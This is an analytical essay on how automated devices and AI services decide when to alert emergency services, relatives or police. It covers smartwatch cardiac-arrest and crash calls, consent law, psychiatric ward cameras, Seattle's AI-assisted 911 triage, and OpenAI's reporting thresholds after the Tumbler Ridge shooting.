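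Real use gives a better estimate. The FDA summary reports an average of one call per 75 person-years, or about 13,300 a year from a million wearers, but doesn't give the number of calls used to calculate it. Jake Sunshine, who works on the feature at Google, said in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) that false calls were rarer after the launch than in the studies, and that emergency services had not complained about them. He gave no figures, and a dispatcher who received one such call a month would be unlikely to complain.

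The share of calls that would be real also depends on how often wearers have cardiac arrests. The usual American estimate is about 350,000 arrests outside hospital a year, or roughly 1 per 1,000 people. That rate is probably too high for wearers, given whom Google excludes. Shah and Sunshine write that recording hundreds of events would take millions of person-years, which suggests an annual rate nearer 1 in 10,000. The table uses both rates and assumes that the watch detects 67% of real arrests.

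| A million wearers for a year | Rate in the studies | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 46,000 unintended, plus the real ones | 13,300 in all |
| Real calls, at 1 arrest per 1,000 people | 670 (1.4%) | 670 (5.0%) |
| Real calls, at 1 arrest per 10,000 people | 67 (0.1%) | 67 (0.5%) |

Therefore, most likely between 0.5% and 5% of calls are real. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the studies recorded only one false call. At the higher arrest rate, the confidence interval around that single false call is alone wide enough for the share to be anywhere from 0.3% to 36%.

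Even if only 1 in 200 calls is real, that could be good enough, because a real call can greatly improve the chance of survival. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses, and 4% survive one that nobody witnesses. Shah and Sunshine treat this gap of 16 percentage points as the improvement a watch might achieve. If they are right and half of the arrests have no witness, the watch would save one life for every 250 to 2,500 calls at the real-use rate.

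The true benefit is probably smaller, because a watch can only phone, while a witness can also start chest compressions and open the door. People found late may also have had less treatable arrests. If the gain is 4 points instead of 16, saving one life takes 1,000 to 10,000 calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after the operator picks up. If each call takes ten minutes of an operator's time, 1,000 calls take about 170 hours, which is a small amount of work to save a life. Sending an ambulance on blue lights to every call would be much harder to justify.

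Outside researchers can't check most of this because Google's data are private. In *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*, Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026) built a detector from recordings of 20 people and published the data. It was up to 97.1% accurate and still gave one false detection an hour. It had no check-in or countdown, so this rate can't be fairly compared with Google's call rate. But the result does show that "97% accurate" means little for a device that looks for a rare event all day.

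There is even less evidence from real arrests. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, a case report from January 2026, describes a patient in intensive care whose heart stopped after doctors withdrew treatment. Software identified the arrest from the watch's data. This was apparently the first published detection of an arrest that doctors hadn't induced, but a heart slowing gradually at the end of life is different from a sudden arrest at home.

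### Calls from the ski slopes

A national average can hide a heavy local burden. Apple introduced Crash Detection with the iPhone 14 in September 2022. The phone calls the emergency number after a jolt that resembles a severe car crash, unless the owner cancels. Apple's watches could already call after a hard fall. That December, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from four ski areas in one weekend, according to The Colorado Sun (2022). None was an emergency. (With none in 71, the true share could still be as high as about 4%.)

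Eastman reports in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* that the county's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January. The January total is about 17 a day for a team of two call-takers. The 126 false calls a day from a million pulse-detecting watches would be spread over a whole country, so a small ski county could easily have the harder job.

These calls also came after a countdown, but skiers didn't notice it. Android Authority attributes this to their layers of clothing, which muffle the buzzing and the alarm. When the phone is deep in a pocket, a skier's failure to respond is therefore poor evidence of an emergency. Many skiers also didn't know the feature existed, because Apple turns it on by default. Google's feature is opt-in, so wearers at least know that the watch may make a call.

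Dispatch centres handled the calls differently. In Summit County, staff phoned back every time, and if the skier didn't answer, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. In Grand County, which received 20 to 30 calls a day, dispatchers often screened the call and phoned back only if something else suggested trouble. Grand County's approach saves a lot of work, but it amounts to a second, unwritten escalation threshold, and nobody has measured how many injured skiers it would miss.

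Some automatic calls came from real emergencies. In Vail, two iPhones alerted the centre at the same moment because their owners had been in a car crash, the kind of accident the software was built for. Dispatchers in Pitkin County had helped hikers whose watches called after they fell, but had not yet helped a skier this way. Summit County, Utah, received up to 25 alerts on a busy day. In KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022), the county's dispatch supervisor said that most weren't major crashes, but that in serious accidents the alerts let her connect with the ski patrol.

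So switching the feature off everywhere would be a mistake. A phone that uses GPS to detect crashes could instead require stronger evidence on a ski slope, where people often stop suddenly and there are few cars. It could also send alerts from the slope to the ski patrol, who have to check them anyway.

Apple told the Colorado dispatchers it was working on a fix. In late 2022 it released updates that it said would reduce false calls, and a representative visited the Summit County centre. Calls there kept rising through January, though more skiers and new phones could explain the rise even if the updates worked. Ski resorts put up signs asking people to update their devices or turn the feature off. False calls have continued since that winter. Newser's *Apple Watch Calls 911 for Injured Hiker* describes a man whose Apple Watch Ultra 3 called for help after a fall. In it, a deputy in Boise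 County, Idaho, says his dispatchers may get 20 automatic calls a day in peak season, mostly false.

### Better triggers and likelier emergencies

Automatic calls can be more reliable than calls people make themselves. New models of car in Britain have eCall, which phones the emergency number after a serious crash, often when the airbags go off. Occupants can also call by pressing an SOS button. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the button calls in 2024 were false, against about a third of the automatic ones. People pressed the button by mistake, and car dealers pressed it to show customers how it worked. An airbag going off is a much better sign of a crash than a jolt to a phone, because ordinary movements such as adjusting a glove don't set off airbags.

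The choice of wearers matters as much as the sensor. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* (2021) tested a phone on 23 people with a raised risk of falling. The phone detected 27 of their 37 falls and gave one false alarm per person every 46 days, which would mean almost 8 million false alarms a year from a million users. Of its alerts, 37.5% were real, a far higher share than for the pulse detector at any plausible arrest rate, because these people each fell about once every 56 days. A relative or an alarm company could reasonably respond to every alert, but a public emergency line could not handle the alerts from a million healthy people using the same detector.

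### Who pays for a false call

Apple and Google decide how readily their devices call emergency services, but counties and ambulance services pay to respond. Cook County in Minnesota has about 5,200 permanent residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after the jail's inmates. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that the county had spent nearly 30 hours of staff time on false calls, according to an official there. In Colorado, centres answer emergency calls in the order they arrive, so a person with a real emergency may wait behind a false call from a skier's phone. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County centre, described alarm fatigue when she said the calls were "desensitizing us a little bit".

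A maker that ignores the burden its calls place on other people will set C too low in the threshold formula and call too often. Complaints correct this slowly. Summit County's sheriff compared getting Apple's attention to turning a battleship in a bathtub.

Google considered the burden earlier. Shah and colleagues made a low rate of false calls a condition of releasing the feature, and the developers consulted ambulance services about the recorded message. STAT (2025) reported that Google also planned to teach emergency services what the new calls meant. This was overdue in the industry, since the European Emergency Number Association had complained in 2019 that makers often didn't inform emergency services about such features (The Next Web, 2019). Germany's Björn Steiger Foundation campaigns for better emergency care. In heise's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*,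 it sensibly both warns that false fall calls tie up rescuers and welcomes the pulse detector, which could shorten the response to arrests that nobody sees.

A maker could also pay for people to screen the calls. Some British cars send their eCalls to a private call handler, who decides whether to pass them to the emergency line. Commercial alarm services for older people work similarly. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, a Czech study of 216 clients, the monitoring centre received 4,409 alarms, including 300 from automatic fall detection. Only 16.6% needed the centre to intervene, and 55.3% were accidental. Whoever runs the centre has to handle the accidental alarms, so they have a reason to reduce them.

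It makes sense to screen crash and fall alerts from ski slopes this way. A person in cardiac arrest doesn't have time for screening, so it makes sense to let lost-pulse calls go straight through, as long as they stay rare.

### False alerts about heart rhythm

Many watches also warn their wearers about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. These alerts don't call anyone, so a false one mostly harms the wearer. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) reports on 85 people over 50 who had survived a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The participants wore a watch and a medical heart monitor for two weeks. Fifteen received alerts, but the heart monitor showed no atrial fibrillation in ten of them.

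At the end of the two weeks, the ten people with false alerts rated their physical health 7.5 points lower, relative to people without alerts. They were also less confident about managing their symptoms. Their anxiety didn't change significantly, which is surprising if worry caused the decline. Nearly all of the drop in physical health came from the five people with more than two false alerts, whose ratings fell by 14 points, compared with 1 point for the other five.

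Five people is a tiny group, and the researchers didn't adjust for other differences. Of the 35 false alerts, 11 came from other irregular heartbeats, which can make people feel unwell even without an alert. Still, it is plausible that repeated alerts do more harm than one or two, and this gives designers a reason to limit repeats.

Better software would help more. Most of the false alerts came from noisy signals, and the number fell from 35 to 6 when Tran and colleagues ran a newer algorithm on the recordings. In Fitbit's own validation study of 225 people, 98.2% of positive detections were correct, according to Innolitics. But the watches, wearers and methods differed between the two studies, so that figure may not apply to a stroke survivor with frequent extra heartbeats.

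### AI that makes the first call

In South Korea, Talking Buddy, an AI system from Naver Cloud, makes routine calls to tens of thousands of older people every day and talks with them for a few minutes about sleep, medicines and how they feel. If it detects something unusual, it alerts a social worker. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes a 2024 call to Chung Yun-hee, a 77-year-old who had severe abdominal pain and vomiting. She managed only a few words before ending the call. The system alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and surgeons operated on her for an acute hernia.

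This approach suits people like those in Cambridge who didn't press their alarms, because they only have to answer the phone. It also sends the alert to someone who can ring back, so a false alarm wastes much less than sending an ambulance would. But one rescue doesn't show how many alerts were needless or how many sick people told the software they were fine. If the system made 30,000 calls a day and wrongly flagged even 1% of them, social workers would have 300 needless alerts to follow up daily.

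A daily call is also far too slow for a cardiac arrest. Someone who falls at a random time would wait twelve hours on average for the next call, which is better than lying there until a visitor comes but much worse than having a working pendant.

The calls can also reveal more than the person meant to share. Some people play the piano for Talking Buddy or invite it to lunch, though they know it is a machine. Someone who talks to it that freely may mention a fall she would have kept from her family, and the software may report it to a social worker. She should know before the first call what the software will report and to whom.

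The service must also decide what to do when nobody picks up, and it helps to know how often each person normally misses the daily call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on any given day 1 person in 1,000 has an emergency that stops them from answering. If a woman normally misses one call in 100, a missed call raises the chance that she is having an emergency to about 9%, which is enough to send a neighbour round. For a man who normally misses half of his calls, the chance rises to only 0.2%, so the software should just try again later.

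## What patients and clinicians would permit, and what consent rules allow

In the threshold formula, r is the share of people in trouble who don't want help. A survey can estimate r only by asking about a specific action in a specific emergency, because someone who likes the idea of AI in hospitals may still not want software to phone her son.

### What prescribers would allow

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 American clinicians about AI agents that prescribe drugs without anyone reviewing each prescription. Three-quarters were doctors, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Utah is already running a pilot in which an agent processes renewals for 192 drugs.

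Only 23.5% of respondents supported letting an agent renew low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported it for patients with complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs.

LaRocco and colleagues then described an agent that stops and passes the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without this safeguard. This doesn't mean they would permit it with the safeguard, because respondents had no option to reject AI prescribing altogether, and someone who opposed it in every form would probably have chosen the same answer.

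The clinicians also compared the safety of two agents with that of one that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. An agent with well-calibrated confidence averaged 3.71. One with poorly calibrated confidence averaged 2.06, so they rated it less safe than no escalation. Clinicians may have expected to stop worrying about prescriptions the agent didn't send them, which would explain the low rating even though random escalation would get some prescriptions reviewed.

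When asked who should set the threshold, respondents gave no single option a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies representing several groups, including patients, together received 59.5% of the answers. Only 5.3%, about seven people, chose the AI company, although Apple and Google already set the thresholds on their own devices.

Clinicians want different information after an escalation depending on why the agent is unsure. When several drugs were equally defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, only 36.9% wanted a summary, while 46.9% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. A ward monitor could likewise indicate whether the readings are borderline or it has data on few similar patients, since the two call for different responses from a nurse.

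Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that the topic drew more negative answers than a wider sample would give. The survey included no patients. In its scenarios about a harmful prescription, the patient had agreed to the AI's involvement, but the clinicians still held the patient least responsible.

### What people say and what they do

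Patients' answers about monitoring depend on what they think the alternative is. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology* describes a high-secure psychiatric hospital in England where a wall-mounted camera in the bedroom could check a patient's pulse and breathing. Staff also looked in every 15 minutes, and patients complained of noise and of lights shone through the window at night. Most patients preferred the camera to the checks, though most also said they had no choice about how staff watched them. They might have answered very differently if asked only whether they wanted a camera in their bedroom. Most staff did not want the camera to replace the checks, so a patient who accepted it to get some sleep could easily have ended up with both the camera and the checks.

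Agreeing to a device doesn't show what someone will do with it. In most of the Cambridge falls where someone needed a call alarm, they didn't press it, and a third of the trial patients who received a defibrillator vest hardly wore it. People may also accept care they had previously ruled out. For example, a woman who has always said she would never go back to hospital may change her mind when she can't breathe.

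A service could learn more by phoning each person a week after sending them an ambulance and asking whether they would want the same response next time, because they would be answering about something that had happened to them. The calls would miss everyone who died, and people who are glad to be alive may forget how strongly they objected.

The same caution applies to clinicians. Respondents in LaRocco and colleagues' study accepted more responsibility when they had reviewed a case themselves, but nobody tested whether they would still do so when they didn't know the patient and had too little time.

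### When staff may treat without consent

A doctor normally needs an adult patient's consent before treating her. The emergency exception applies when she can't decide for herself, waiting would endanger her life or risk serious harm, and nobody with authority to decide for her is available in time. The doctor may then do only what the emergency requires. The details vary between countries; in England, staff rely mainly on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which permits them to act in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity.

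The emergency exception to consent assumes that most people would want to be saved, so it doesn't apply when a patient is known to have refused the treatment. In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash, carrying a card that refused blood because she was a Jehovah's Witness. The doctor, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her a transfusion because he believed she would otherwise die. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but after she recovered she sued him. He argued that he couldn't be sure the card still expressed her wishes. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that he had no good reason to doubt it and upheld an award of $20,000 for battery, although nobody had criticised his medical skill.

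A monitor that phones for an ambulance leaves treatment to the crew, who can assess the person when they arrive and decide whether the exception applies. This is one reason a call needs less certainty than a treatment. A defibrillator treats the patient without a crew to check its decision, so the patient has to consent before it acts.

The exception also applies only when there was no time to ask for consent. If a company sold a fall detector six months before the wearer's first fall, it had time to ask whether the wearer would want an ambulance called.

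Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and under the 2005 Act staff must presume that an adult has it. She lacks it if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise choice isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. Pressing "I'm fine" on a watch shows only that she can communicate, and it may not show even that if she was just trying to stop the noise. Low oxygen or new confusion is a reason to doubt her answer, but someone has to talk to her to find out whether she understands what she is refusing.

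People can also refuse treatment in advance. In England, a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. If it is valid and covers the situation, it binds the clinicians. A do-not-resuscitate form records a recommendation about resuscitation to guide whoever is present, but doesn't bind them in the same way.

### A refusal the device doesn't know about

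Suppose a man of 79 with severe heart failure has declined resuscitation and wears a watch that detects falls and a lost pulse. If his heart stops and the watch calls an ambulance, the crew may start chest compressions before anyone finds his paperwork. But he probably would want an ambulance if he broke his hip. A single switch for emergency calls wouldn't let him refuse the first call and allow the second. He needs a separate setting for each kind of emergency, and someone should go through the settings with him again whenever his health changes.

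Even then, the watch can misidentify the emergency. Most lost-pulse calls are probably false, and a man who has fainted with a weak pulse has not refused help for fainting. Calling a neighbour or a nurse who knows about his decision may suit him better than calling an ambulance or calling no one.

Suppose he also has an implanted defibrillator and is dying at home. His doctor has recorded a do-not-resuscitate order, but that doesn't reprogram the device. If his failing heart goes into a rhythm that the defibrillator treats, the device will shock him, perhaps several times and while he is awake. He consented to this years ago, when he expected a shock to give him more years of life.

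The New Jersey hospitals' software checks whether a patient is receiving comfort care before it texts the response team. An implanted defibrillator can't make that check, so a person has to. When a doctor records a decision against resuscitation, the hospital's software could prompt her to ask whether the patient has a defibrillator and wants the shocks switched off. She needs to ask because some people refuse chest compressions but would accept a shock. A technician can turn off the shocks and leave the pacing on. If there is no time for that, a clinician can usually suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the device.

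### Three positions on one case

The law settles how to handle a clear refusal, but gives much less guidance on a doubtful one. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is at home wearing her finger clip. When she set it up, she agreed to let a clinic see her readings, but nobody asked her about ambulances. At two in the morning her oxygen saturation falls to 86%. A prompt to call for help appears on the monitor, and she taps "no".

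People who would act only with advance consent would not send the ambulance. They think a person's home and body are hers, and a company that wants permission to intervene should ask while she is well. Their rule gives designers a strong reason to ask and stops them from treating every unanswered question as a yes. The monitor could still alert the clinic, because she agreed to that. But if the clinic is closed, she may die because someone forgot to include a question in the setup. The rule is much easier to defend if nobody can finish the setup without answering the question.

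Others would presume consent when a life is at stake and the person can't answer, because rescue, unlike death, leaves the person able to refuse further treatment. They would call the ambulance if the woman had not responded at all. But she tapped, and she may be confused, so they first have to decide whether the tap counts as an answer.

Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice isn't voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. John Stuart Mill gave the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). At 86%, the woman's "no" may be a symptom, so a soft paternalist would take the smallest step that could show whether it is voluntary,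 such as having a nurse phone her. If she explains that she knows she could die and wants to stay at home, the nurse should leave her there. If she can't say what day it is, the nurse should send the ambulance, and the hospital should ask her again once she can think clearly.

All three would lead to the same decision if she had written a clear refusal of hospital treatment for pneumonia before she fell ill. They differ only for people who never had the chance to answer or whose answer is in doubt. For those people, soft paternalism seems the best guide, because it gives a doubtful answer some weight without letting it decide whether the person lives. It needs someone available to make the call at two in the morning. If nobody is available, it is better to risk sending an unwanted ambulance than to risk not sending a needed one, since she can send the crew away.

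Soft paternalism is also easy to abuse. Whoever decides which choices are voluntary can declare any inconvenient refusal involuntary, and staff on psychiatric wards have more opportunity to do that than people almost anywhere else.

### Cameras on mental health wards

The camera in the high-secure hospital was part of Oxevision, an infrared video system that also alerts staff to a patient's movements. In England, 40% of NHS mental health trusts use it, according to *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients' bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026). The Lampard Inquiry is investigating deaths among mental health patients in Essex, where the local trust used the cameras. It asked other trusts how they handle consent, and the table draws on its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Staff use seclusion rooms to isolate a patient from others.

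| Trust | Where it has used the cameras | Consent | If a patient objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Camera stays off until the patient agrees | Staff can overrule a patient who lacks capacity, if they think it is in the patient's best interests |
| North East London | Bedrooms and seclusion rooms | At first not required; later required in bedrooms, but not in seclusion | Under the first rules, staff turned it off "if clinically safe to do so" |
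| East London | Seclusion rooms only | "Not always sought" | Staff discuss it, and the patient can't opt out without their agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | A seclusion room and a unit for one patient, until 2022 | Not sought | Patients in the seclusion room could raise objections |

East London's managers argue that people in seclusion are often too distressed to discuss consent, and that asking could upset them further and delay monitoring. This is essentially the argument for the emergency exception, and it is reasonable for the first hour. It is weaker by the next morning, when the patient may be calmer, and it doesn't rule out asking patients on admission what they would want if they were later secluded.

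NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025 as national guidance, tells staff always to seek consent from patients who have capacity, and never to apply a technology to everyone on a ward. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask whoever can legally consent for her, such as a person with a lasting power of attorney. Otherwise, they should make a best-interests decision with her family, carers or advocate. When she regains capacity, they must ask for her consent. They should also give her a written explanation of how to withdraw consent. A camera that is always on in seclusion is hard to reconcile with those rules, but hospitals can probably ignore them without much consequence. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the guidance "a weak appeal" that doesn't oblige trusts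 to do anything.

Asking for consent may not be enough on a locked ward. The North East London trust's own review in July 2025 found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, although the trust's rules by then required such consent in bedrooms. The trust has since removed the camera system from most wards but kept it on by default in seclusion rooms and in the suites where police bring people in crisis. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings*, a 2026 interview study, notes that a patient's legal status doesn't show whether she has capacity, but that the imbalance of power could make it hard for her to refuse. A patient who hopes to go home soon may agree to whatever the staff suggest. Trusts could check how often patients refuse, because if nobody on a ward ever does, the patients may not believe they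 are allowed to.

The case for presuming consent also depends on the camera doing some good, and the evidence for that is poor. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a 2024 systematic review, found nine studies of Oxevision. All but the one at the high-secure hospital reported conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated those same eight as low quality. NHS England repeats the conclusion of a review it requested, that the evidence doesn't support using surveillance technology to improve safety or care, or to save money. An executive at Lio, which makes the system, told the Lampard Inquiry that it had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could have come to serious harm. That may be true, but without a comparison nobody knows how many of those patients staff would have reached anyway.

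Being watched can harm some of these patients. Sophie Alderman, who was 27 and feared being spied on, killed herself in 2022 on an Essex ward with a camera in her bedroom. In Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* (2026), her mother says there was no clear record that Sophie had understood or consented to the camera, and that nobody answered the system's alert. A lawyer for other families describes staff muting alerts before another patient died. These are the families' accounts of patients who were watched but got no response, and they don't show that the cameras caused the deaths. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that patients in their own study at the high-secure hospital also reported paranoia and anxiety.

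The dispute continues. Rethink Mental Illness' *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023, updated February 2025) calls for a pause until hospitals can show that they follow NHS England's principles. The Information Commissioner opened an inquiry in June 2026. In October, lawyers for bereaved families asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026).

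### Software listening to Seattle's emergency calls

Patients on an English ward can at least see the camera, but the Seattle Fire Department didn't tell people who phoned 911 about a medical emergency that software from Corti, a Danish company, was analysing their calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the software has analysed every such call since December 2023. It shows the dispatcher a message when its analysis indicates that the caller should go to a nurse line instead of getting an ambulance straight away. The city never reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance.

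Presumed consent is a poor defence of Seattle's software, which suggests giving callers less help than they asked for. That defence works for treating an unconscious man because he would almost certainly want more help than he can ask for. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line from Texas, and the city's time limits don't apply to ambulances that the nurses order. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours after a dispatcher transferred her to the line, and she died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit. This happened before the software's prompts began, but they now steer more people to the same line.

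The department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The fire chief repeated this to a council committee, as Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. This is a fair point about professional approval, but it doesn't address the caller's consent. The prompts also seem to influence dispatchers, since the department credits them with a 32% rise in transfers to the nurse line, though Corti's press release had put the rise at 50%. Nobody has shown whether those extra transfers were safe. The department had no outcome figures to share in May 2026, and officials later said that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. The medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another. They didn't, but he still wants to extend them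 to more serious calls.

Asking every caller for permission would be impractical, and even a notice at the start of the call could do harm. If survival falls by 7–10% per minute, as the Pixel Watch's developers assume, a ten-second recorded message would reduce the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by between 1% and 2%. Seattle could have told the public through its website and a council hearing without delaying any calls, but officials confirmed that they were using AI to monitor calls only after a newspaper had been asking for two months. *When AI is watching patient care* (Flynn, 2020) reports that three academics writing about cameras in hospitals argued that hospitals should be "eager to educate patients" about such technology.

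The dispatcher can also ask the caller during the call. If the software is right that she can safely wait for a nurse, the dispatcher has ten seconds to explain that an ambulance may take longer if she waits, and to ask whether she still wants one immediately.

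## Cases: chatbots that alert relatives or the police

People who phone 911 in Seattle have asked for help, but someone who tells OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that they want to die or to shoot their classmates usually hasn't. OpenAI runs software that looks for such conversations. It has one procedure for alerting a friend when a user may kill themselves, which depends on the user's consent, and another for alerting the police when a user may kill someone else, which does not.

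### A friend the user chose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first procedure, which launched in May of that year. An adult user nominates another adult, and the feature turns on only if that person accepts within a week. If the software later detects talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, it warns the user that OpenAI may alert her contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact herself. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in with her, and includes nothing she wrote.

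This is about as specific as advance consent gets. The user knows which emergency the message is for, who will receive it and how little it will reveal. It can't go to an estranged brother unless she named him. A friend she named probably also knows where she lives, and OpenAI may not.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user always gets a warning before a reviewer sees her conversation for this purpose, and without a warning her contact will hear nothing. The instructions describe no way to cancel a pending message, so the warning is not a check-in. She might be able to stop the message by removing her contact in the settings, which she can do at any time. If that works, the feature won't reach someone determined to avoid help. Otherwise, her earlier consent overrides what she wants now. Either rule is defensible, but she should know when she signs up which one applies.

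OpenAI tries to finish each review within an hour, which is too slow if a suicide attempt is already under way, and the friend may be asleep. The company says this is not an emergency service. The feature also does nothing for people with nobody to nominate, some of whom are probably in the most danger.

Under a separate arrangement for teenagers, parents can link their account to their child's. OpenAI (2025) said it may notify these parents of possible serious self-harm, sharing only what they or emergency responders need to protect the child.

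### A report to the police

The second procedure also starts with software, which flags conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A few cases get a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

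| | Trusted Contact | Report to the police |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | The user's suicide | Violence against other people |
| **Who agreed beforehand** | The user and the contact | Nobody |
| **Warning to the user** | Before the review | None described |
| **Who decides** | A small trained team | Reviewers, then investigators |
| **Threshold** | The conversation may indicate a serious safety concern | Imminent and credible risk |
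| **What the recipient learns** | That suicide came up | Information about the user and the conversations |

A person always makes the final decision in OpenAI's procedures, so each procedure has at least two thresholds, one for the software and one for the staff. The staff's threshold is lower for alerting the chosen friend than for alerting the police. The formula for thresholds would suggest this, since an unnecessary message from a friend does much less harm than an unnecessary visit from armed officers.

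Consent also matters less when the danger is to others. A man who plans to kill his classmates would refuse to let a chatbot call the police, but his classmates never agreed to the risk, so his refusal shouldn't prevent the call. Identifying real threats accurately is the harder problem, because many people write about violence when they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. If OpenAI reports them by mistake, they are harmed by an alert meant to protect someone else.

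### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. CGTN (2026) reports that employees debated whether to alert them, and that OpenAI defended its high threshold by citing the unintended consequences of reporting too broadly.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. According to Newsday, OpenAI said then that it had seen no credible or imminent planning in 2025.

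Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only once Van Rootselaar's name was public.

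According to the letter, OpenAI worked on the criteria "several months ago", which would put at least some of that work before the killings. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the killings, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one in time. Hindsight also makes it easier to say that the account deserved a report. A fairer test would mix it with a hundred other banned accounts, hide the outcomes, and ask reviewers which they would report.

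*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits filed against OpenAI in April by the families of seven victims and in September by 30 people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say what the investigators recommended.

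On 21 September British Columbia said it had filed its own suit in California, which it had first announced in July. The province makes the same allegation about the review team's advice and argues that one phone call could have prevented the killings (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised in April for not alerting the police. DW reports that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

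What OpenAI should change depends partly on whether the disputed allegation is true. If the investigators did recommend a report, the staff closest to the evidence thought the threshold had been reached, and rewriting the criteria won't help unless their advice carries more weight. If they didn't, the problem is more likely to be the criteria or how staff applied them. Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of this from the chat logs. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

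The software flagged the first account, so making it more sensitive would not have changed the decision in June 2025. The ban left OpenAI unable to monitor a user it had identified as dangerous, since it didn't recognise her when she came back. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so even a perfect forecast in June would not have shown it to be imminent in the ordinary sense. Requiring imminence is sensible when the aim is to rescue someone without their consent, because if the danger is not imminent there is time to ask them. It makes less sense for a threat to other people, because a likely attack months away is also worth preventing.

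### The accounts that led to nothing

OpenAI's threshold may well have been too high, but the eight deaths alone aren't enough to show that. We also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned whose owners never hurt anyone.

Suppose a report to the police would have had a 50% chance of preventing the eight killings, so that reporting in a case like this one would save four lives on average. The table shows how much harm an unnecessary report could do before reporting every similar account did more harm than good. The numbers of accounts are invented.

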